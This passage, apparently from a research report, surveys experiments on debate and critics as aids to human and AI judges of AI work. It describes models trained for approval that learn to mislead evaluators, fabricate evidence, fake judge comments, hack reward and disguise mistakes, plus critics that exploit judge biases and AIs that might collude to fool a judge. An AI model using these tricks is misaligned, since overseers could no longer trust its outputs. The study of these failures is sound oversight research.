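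Laughlin's conditions help explain why the AI advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could so often talk people into wrong answers. Half of the questions were about physics, and students could not always settle these by thinking. The AI was also free to invent facts, whereas no invented fact about Linda could change the answer to the Linda puzzle.

The head of safety can follow and confirm the objection that none of the twelve models was hiding anything, so that objection meets Laughlin's conditions. The claim that the cheaper test will work on a more capable model doesn't meet them, and when judging it the head of safety is more like the students who were unsure of their answers.

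## Do judges decide better after hearing both sides?

An AI arguing against the cheaper test would have had reason to mention that none of the twelve models was deceptive. Researchers measure how much an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which an AI consultant argues for one answer unopposed. They usually choose the consultant's answer at random, so it is right half the time. In the experiments described here, researchers did not train the AIs on the judges' verdicts.

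### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that exchanges of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a long story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters were people, most of them from a university debating team. They could read the story, while the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations guaranteed to be genuine. Judges chose correctly between two answers 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which they heard from only one side. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the two methods worked equally well.

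In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues also hid the story but used stronger AI debaters. People were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers then made the AIs more persuasive by having them write several arguments and submit the one another model rated most persuasive. This made AI judges less accurate in consultancies, where it helped the wrong side more than the right one, but more accurate in debates. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on those tasks.

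The hidden story probably explains much of the difference. A judge who has not read it gets new evidence from every quotation, and an opponent can quote whatever the first debater left out. A judge who can already see everything benefits only if the debate improves their reasoning. The head of safety is in both positions. The company's records contain facts that nobody has time to look up, and a rival AI could quote them, but no record shows how a more capable model will behave.

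### People who already have an opinion

Judges of real plans often have a view before they hear any arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half accepted mainstream science on the subject and half were sceptics. Each person gave a verdict before and after talking to either one copy of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate). Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Most of debate's advantage came from the mainstream group, and the difference between the methods among sceptics could be due to chance.

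The consultancy results can be sorted by whether the consultant was right, which gives the two measures used for plans.

| Judges who held the consultant's position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant was right | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant was wrong | 39% | 63% |
| d′ | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| c | −0.01 | −0.66 |

The consultant hardly changed how well people told true claims from false ones, but made them much more willing to agree. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed AI judges an explanation. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, about half of the people who had started with the right one gave it up.

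Consultancy also left people too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. After consultancies, they would have done better by always reporting 50% confidence, which scores 0.25.

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that, unlike COVID-19, few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and the 3D printing of organs. They collected 507 human decisions in five experiments. Each participant first said which of two general statements about the subject was true, and then chose between two more specific ones. The participant then read either a three-round debate written by Claude Opus 4.5, with each debater limited to 100 words a round, or a three-round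 consultancy, and chose again.

| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41 (51.3%) | 38 (41.3%) |
| Right after | 39 (48.8%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57 and 73 | 58 and 68 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. However, the debate group happened to start ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve, and the nine-point gap between the final scores could be chance in groups of this size. The changes people made to their answers are better evidence because they depend less on where each group started. After a consultancy, people abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (44% and 41%). After a debate, they abandoned 35% of the wrong answers and only 11% of the right ones.

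Even so, 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Faulty questions may also have caused some of the mistakes, since the researchers wrote the statements and no specialist checked them. One "false" statement says that the United States put public money into supersonic passenger flight and later gave up on it. But the government did help pay for a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971, so a judge who chose that statement had good reason to.

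### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest figure for people in the study.

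Voting seems to have added a few percentage points to the gain from debate. In the three experiments these people came from, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading the debate. If three such people make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 63% of the time, which is close to the actual result. These people had not talked to each other before giving the answers that were counted as their votes.

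In one of these three experiments, people then discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A company that wants several opinions on a plan should therefore collect them before the reviewers meet.

AI judges gained less from debate. On the same questions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be argued out of correct answers.

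The researchers instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief, so that they would start out wrong, and others to hold a true one. GPT-4o then gained seven points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further towards its assigned belief. The instructions may explain some of this, because each judge was told to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change its mind if it heard strong enough reasons in the debate.

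The researchers then put AI judges on panels, with slightly more judges holding one belief than the other. On panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

| Minority judges who changed their answer | Correct minority | Mistaken minority |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
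| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive in the uniform panels, though they add that the models may simply have been less likely to give up the false beliefs. The difference in the panels of three could be chance. The difference between uniform and mixed panels of seven is too large to be chance, but judges in the mixed panels also had invented personal backgrounds, so the panels differed in two ways. Discussion improved the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Requiring three copies of Claude to agree did harm, with accuracy falling from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels that began with a correct majority.

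### Rhetoric with an opponent present

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study from Brown University, tested whether rhetoric still influences people when an opponent can reply. In debates about four detective stories with known solutions, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Neither could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to include one of four devices: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, a logical fallacy, or repeated appeals to the facts that side had presented first. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose who they thought was guilty, with a small bonus for being right.

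On average, the devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant on its own, so the study does not show which of them works.

The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. The researchers showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and used it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result is therefore more relevant to an AI that drafts many arguments and submits the one a judge is most likely to accept, since it would select arguments in much the same way.

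Even without the devices, the judges named the culprit in about 51% of the debates, when guessing would give 50%. The task was hard because the researchers had picked the suspect most readers of the story had wrongly accused as the innocent one. No group heard only one side, so the study does not show whether hearing an opponent makes rhetoric less effective.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study attributes this difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed for each story, and some stories were much easier than others. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. With only four stories, the right side may have happened to speak first in the easier ones.

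People who noticed the rhetoric were somewhat less swayed by it. The 30% who could say which side had used a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit. Confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either, since people who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. In the study by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, people who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time. A company would have to test its own reviewers before treating their confidence as evidence that they are right.

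### When a critic helps

In most of these experiments, the researchers told each AI which side to take. A company might instead ask an independent critic for its honest opinion of a plan. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested something close to this with AI judges on programming problems and grid puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debates, another copy of that model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed and why. The weaker judge could see the whole problem and decided whether the answer was correct.

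The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 14 to 16 points. It made no detectable difference in the other two. One of the successful pairs consisted of two sizes of the model Qwen3.5, tested on programming problems, and the proposer was right about 74% of the time. The published error counts give these approximate rates.

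| Qwen3.5 judge | After the proposer's case alone | After a debate with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 61% | 33% |
| Right answers rejected | 5% | 5% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| c | −1.0 | −0.6 |

Here the judge became both stricter and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it still accepted a third of the wrong answers. The benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better than before when it heard only the proposer, so the critic added 7.3 points to the combined score instead of 14.0. With a larger model as the judge, the critic added 3.3 points, for the same reason.

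Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. On one problem, the critic correctly warned that the proposer's program would fail if the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The two conditions are a plausible explanation but need more testing, because the study had only five pairs.

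The judges accepted wrong answers much more often than they rejected right ones. Each of the five pairs worked under four set-ups, with or without a critic and with or without further speeches. In 14 of these 20 combinations, false acceptances made up at least 70% of the judge's errors. This happened even though the proposers were right more often than wrong, which gave the judges more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. Leike's argument that a company can tolerate rejecting good plans depends on a judge strict enough to reject them, and most of these judges were far too lenient.

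Discussion after the critic's first statement added almost nothing. In the successful pairs, a judge who read only that statement reached the same verdict as one who read the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant who defended its own answer, rather than a critic, gave no detectable benefit with one judge and made another judge worse. For a plan whose claims the head of safety can check, one independent critique may therefore be nearly as useful as a full debate, and it takes fewer resources.

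### From test questions to plans

Like the head of safety, the judges in these experiments knew less than the AIs, or could do less, and had to decide based on what the AIs told them.

Their choice was usually simpler, though, because exactly one of two statements was true, so a good objection to one was also a reason to choose the other. But the cheaper test and the slow one could both be bad, or a third test could be better than either. The experiments also made each answer equally likely to be right, whereas in the running example only one plan in five is good. Suppose the head of safety judged plans as well as the people in the experiment by Khan and colleagues judged answers, at 88%, and made both kinds of mistake equally often. A good plan would then be about 7 times as likely to be approved as a bad one, and approval would raise the probability that a plan was good from 20% to about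 65%. The decision needed evidence of more than 40 to 1. Approval from two such reviewers would provide about 54 to 1 if their mistakes were independent, but reviewers who have read the same debate are likely to have missed the same things.

Researchers can score judges only on questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues used questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly, so the story always contained the evidence one side needed. But both AIs may be unable to tell whether the cheaper test will work on a more capable model, and in that case no quotation would settle the question.

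The debates in that experiment were also short, at most 900 words each. That is too short for an obfuscated argument, one with so many steps that nobody can find the flaw, so the results provide little evidence about how judges would cope with one.

Most judges in the more recent studies were members of the public recruited online. A company's head of safety would know much more, which could make debate more useful, because an expert can better check an objection, or less useful, because an expert needs less help. The best human scores came from judges with practice. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate, and Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the best 21. But those judges also had the easier kind of task, in which debaters quoted from a story the judges couldn't see, so it is unclear how much of their success came from experience. In the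 detective study, people who said they were used to judging debates did no better than anyone else.

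## What happens when AI is trained to convince a judge

None of the AIs in those experiments had learned from the judges' verdicts. But companies do train models on approval, which could teach a model to do better work or only to make its mistakes more convincing. To find out which, researchers can choose a subject with known answers, train a model on a judge's approval alone, and use the answers only to measure what it has learned.

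### People as judges

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They gave small language models two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program to solve a given problem.

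The training reward was designed to approximate human approval. For the reading task, it came from a reward model trained on people's ratings of either similar arguments or chatbot answers in general. For the programming task, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checking a program usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

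Thirty-five human evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers to the reading task. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote.

| | Reading (ratings of similar arguments) | Reading (general chatbot ratings) | Programming |
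|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | 29.6% and 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| Rise in overall approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first column, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

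Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself, sometimes arguing for one answer at the start and the other by the end. After training, its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators tried. One passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models did improve, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

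Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and re-ran part of the experiment, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the model in the reading task was trained on only about the first tenth of a typical passage. They estimated that 86% to 88% of these fragments did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

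They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. However, they repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also judge without seeing everything.

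The evaluators accepted more wrong answers, so the experiment shows that training a model for approval can make its mistakes more convincing when it has little chance of being right. The experiment is poor evidence about ordinary training, where a model can often raise its score by doing the task better. Planning can resemble either situation. An agent can look up whether two safety tests agreed on twelve models, but when it predicts how a more capable model will behave, it is in much the same position as a model that has read only a tenth of the story.

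### AI models as judges

An agent's work on a single task can run to millions of words, too many for people to rate quickly, so another model often has to judge it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics problems with a judge that saw each answer but had no answer key. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

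The judge must have passed at least 65% of wrong answers before training and at least 92% afterwards, even if it passed every right one. Right answers were therefore at most about 1.5 times as likely to pass as wrong ones before training, and at most 1.1 times as likely afterwards. The mistakes also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. A strict panel of models from three different families accepted 55% of them, so a jury of different models would have given only limited protection. Zhou's models did little reasoning before they answered, which left them more room for error than usual.

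Such mistakes can look ordinary. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly works out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model nearly five times as large, accepts the answer.

Wang trained two small models with a range of judges. The table shows results for the smaller one, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), with three judges from the same family. The last column uses a fixed threshold at which each judge initially accepted 80% of right answers.

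| Judge's parameters | Right answers, before and after | Answers accepted, before and after | Wrong answers accepted during training, at first and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33% and 9% | 68% and 100% | 45% and 99% |
| 3 billion | 33% and 25% | 57% and 91% | 27% and 86% |
| 7 billion | 33% and 33% | 47% and 58% | 16% and 47% |

The same model did not detectably improve when Wang rewarded it for true answers, so its accuracy with the largest judge may have stayed flat only because the training was too short. Short training cannot explain why its accuracy fell with the two weaker judges.

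Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start accepted fewer wrong ones later. Other researchers expect such mistakes to depend on how far the judge lags behind the model. The judge's own skill fits Wang's results somewhat better than this gap does, but 12 combinations were too few to tell which explanation is right. If Wang is right, a company gains more from improving its reviewers than from limiting its agents' capabilities.

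### Training the judge as well

In the experiments above, the judges stayed the same while the models learned to exploit them. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, trained both the model and the judge. A large model (the prover) wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a model with about a thousandth of its computing power (the verifier) judged them.

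The prover played one of two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the latest solutions and the known answers, so that tricks that had worked before would be less likely to work again. They wanted a verifier that would accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could produce.

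Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a wrong solution that convinced the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution is correct until it multiplies 9 by 5 and gets 36. A later one does its arithmetic correctly but makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so the reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

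The researchers also asked people to judge solutions, giving them 45 seconds for each. When the prover was trained only to get right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors in judging these as in judging less optimised solutions. They judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as those written before the prover had any training. But the helpful prover's own accuracy improved only half as much as that of the prover trained purely for right answers. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax.

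It may be possible to make a model's solutions easier to check without making them less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the prover into two models, one trained only for correctness and another that translates the first model's solutions into a form the verifier can check. It reports no loss of accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried dropping the two roles and rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were right, then trained the next verifier on the solutions it had written. The verifiers became harder to fool, but people were no better at judging the solutions than before. The finding about people comes from a pilot study with flaws in its design.

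Every version of the method needs problems with known answers, because the researchers have to tell the verifier which convincing solutions were wrong. A company could train a model on mathematics and hope that it still writes checkable arguments when it proposes safety tests. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether this would work, because they used only one set of problems.

### Adding a critic to the training

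Debate can be used to train AI on questions without known answers. The first experiments on training AI to debate used questions about stories and assigned each debater a side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against copies of themselves. The paper did not examine whether training on a judge's verdicts makes a model better at finding the answer on its own.

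Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is training on AI feedback). The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

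In the simplest set-up, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate set-up, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. Both roles could reason privately at any length, but the critic's visible argument was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

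Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model rewarded for true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The two-point gain is small, and the paper probably overstates the certainty of that gain because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. For a company that cannot measure accuracy, avoiding the later decline matters more than the gain.

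The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. The score fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. But the score depends on both the judge's discrimination and its acceptance threshold. For the judge in the first section of this report, it would have fallen from about 0.41 to 0.34 because arguments made the judge more lenient, even though its discrimination (d′) stayed at 1.37.

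When trained without a critic, the solver learned some crude tricks. It added fake comments from the judge to its solutions, and by the later stages of training it did so nearly every time. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When trained with a critic, the solver did not learn these tricks, though it still skipped steps.

Two simpler remedies made things worse. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked which was better, as in ordinary training from human feedback, the model learned to exploit this setup even faster. Making the model set out its solution in short numbered steps caused accuracy to peak lower and then fall faster.

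The critic helped most when the judge was weak. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its replies to 50 words, so it probably could no longer solve the problems alone. This weakened judge was least reliable with no critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when the solver could answer the critic. When the solver could answer, training reached nearly the same accuracy as with the normal judge and a critic.

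### When the critic misleads the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards longer arguments. Without a word limit, it wrote at great length and soon won almost every debate. In a commentary on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers add that accuracy then collapsed. They think this probably happens by default, and admit that a word limit may also stop the critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake.

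Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. With the weak judge, it invented quotations. Telling the critic to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward came only from getting solutions rejected.

Lennie Wells and colleagues had worse problems with their critics in a similar 2026 experiment. They trained a Qwen3 model on competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the main judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first said the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

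| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | Had much left to learn | Could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers restricted its reasoning |
| Limit on the critic's argument | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rose, then fell | Rose |
| Accuracy with a critic | Rose higher and held | Rose higher with the weak judge |
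| Judge's reliability with a critic | Held up | Fell, as it rejected more right solutions |

The longer limit may explain much of the difference, because it gave Wells and colleagues' critic more room for the sort of argument that had won DeepMind's critic almost every debate. The experiments also used different models, problems and training methods, and Wells and colleagues reported only one run of each set-up.

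Accuracy could rise while the judge was getting worse because a solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these to 25% and 5%. A right solution is still 20 points more likely to be accepted, so training still favours it. When a solver learns to disguise its mistakes, the judge accepts wrong solutions nearly as often as right ones, and little of this difference remains. A critic that makes the judge too strict therefore does less damage to training than a solver that makes it too lenient. But anyone who relied on the strict judge to approve solutions would lose most of the right ones.

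It is unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. In a small test on ten programming questions, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to 20 programs and submitted the one the judge rated highest. When there were more programs to choose from, the judge approved more of the submitted programs, but fewer of them were correct. Adding an untrained critic prevented this, and selecting the critic's arguments in the same way added little. But in DeepMind's preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave no benefit.

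### Training without an answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers could see when training had begun to go wrong because they had the correct answers. A company that trains an agent to propose safety tests would see only that reviewers were approving more of the agent's proposals. Approvals would rise whether the proposals were getting better or their faults were getting harder to find, so the company would not know when to stop training.

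People can spot some warning signs without knowing the correct answers. A critic that wins almost every debate is probably exploiting the judge, and a person reading a few solutions would notice one written to look like the judge's verdict. Faults like the mistaken sum of 31 are much easier to miss, and a flaw in a safety test can be harder to find than a mistake in addition.

The company could also use a second judge that is not used in the training. The DeepMind researchers suggest a more capable model for this role when tasks lack clear answers. A second judge would catch tricks that work only on the first, but Zhou found that many convincing mistakes fool other judges too. Agreement between the two would therefore be weak evidence that the training was going well.

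A better check is to mix in proposals whose quality the company already knows, such as tests staff have secretly made worse, and to keep measuring how many of these the judge accepts. The company would have to keep making new ones from the agent's recent work, because the agent's mistakes change as it trains. But staff can plant only faults they understand, so this check would miss any they do not know to look for.

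Tricks for convincing a judge may also carry over from one kind of work to another. When the DeepMind researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific. If the same is true of plans, an agent could learn to win approval by working on a few proposals that nobody can check, then use the same methods in proposals that reviewers could otherwise have judged well.

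A critic that is useful in training may give poor advice afterwards. DeepMind's design discards the critic and keeps only the solver's first answer, so the researchers do not mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver improves. But a head of safety who asked that critic about the cheaper test would get objections whether or not the test was good. The researchers also warn that debate works only if both sides try to win, and that two AIs that already share a harmful aim could cooperate to fool the judge.

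## How well written cases predict results

In the experiments so far, researchers knew the right answers before the judges gave theirs, but nobody knows in advance whether a research plan will work. To find out how well experts judge written plans, someone has to collect their ratings, carry out the plans and compare the ratings with the results. This takes months of skilled work even for a few dozen plans.

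### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with ideas for improving language models' answers by changing the instructions the models receive. In an earlier study, experts rated such ideas without knowing whether a human researcher or an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them, and gave the AI's ideas higher scores.

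For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas, assigned at random within the topics they preferred. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 an idea from the AI. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers then scored the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

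| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers judging the written proposals scored the AI's ideas 1.2 points higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness. After people had tried the ideas, the AI's scored 0.7 points lower. The AI's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on all four measures, which is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas compared with the human ones. The study is only weak evidence that the AI's ideas were actually worse, because it covered just 43 ideas and the final difference could be due to chance.

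An idea's score on paper was only weakly related to its later score in most cases, so a company could not correct for the drop by subtracting two points from every AI proposal. Among the AI's ideas, those that reviewers had found most exciting on paper even tended to be less exciting afterwards. That result is uncertain because it rests on 24 ideas, but there was little sign that reviewers could have picked out the AI's best ideas in advance.

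Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers thought the researchers had followed the AI's ideas about as faithfully as the others, and gave the code for both the same average score. Researchers spent less time on the AI's ideas (94 hours on average, compared with 113), but they knew those topics slightly better. They made about three changes per project in both groups.

The researchers weakened six of the AI's ideas by using software to assess a model's answers, which saved time and money, instead of the experts or native speakers the ideas called for. One reviewer had said that using native speakers could be a major contribution of one idea, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for not using people. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

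The main reason was probably that reviewers of a written idea had to imagine the results. Several assumed the idea would work when they rated it. Reviewers of the finished projects could see, for example, that an elaborate method for making a model more empathetic was hardly better than asking it to be empathetic. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the written ideas had almost entirely overlooked.

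Selection may have contributed too. In the earlier study, the agent produced thousands of candidate ideas on each topic, and a model ranked them. If that model shared the human reviewers' tastes, the top ideas were probably overrated, as in any search for the best-looking plan. Si and colleagues did not separate this effect from any tendency of the AI to write more attractively than people.

The ideas all concerned ways of prompting a model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. A current model might propose better ideas or describe them more convincingly, so the gap could now be smaller or larger. Current agents can also test their own ideas, so that nobody has to guess the results from a description.

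### Letting benchmarks decide

The Anthropic agents mentioned in the first section work this way. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes how they tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

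Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. On every benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 40%. A method that closes 90%, 30% and 0% has the same ordinary average but scores zero. An agent therefore could not win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another.

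The agents might have scored well on these benchmarks only because they had learned to satisfy them, so the researchers added three tests that the agents had not optimised for.

| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden benchmark | Questions from another dataset or an unseen part of the same one | The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten faults |
| Automated audit | Another AI invented situations to provoke the fault, over one to five turns | The chosen method did better on almost every fault and length |
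| Larger models | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size | The gains on the hidden benchmark persisted |

The audit is the cleanest of these tests because the researchers did not use audit scores to select anything, whereas they used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. The variety of benchmarks also mattered, since improvements did not carry over when agents optimised only one. A company that replaced several tests with one cheap test and then trained models to pass it could expect the same problem.

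Scores for following instructions also fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, which a summary could easily omit. All ten had passed a check meant to reject any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but the sample was so small that the check would miss most losses below about 11 to 13 points. The researchers acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability stayed the same.

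They also collected 30 ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the people could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high. The comparison still shows how much an author can gain from trying an idea instead of only describing it.

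Before each experiment, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. The system locked the text so that the agent could not revise its rationale to fit the result. The researchers could also compare the descriptions with what happened. Methods that an AI judge rated as more complex scored higher overall, but mainly because the agents' methods became both more complex and better over time. Among methods from the same stage of the work, the relationship weakened or reversed.

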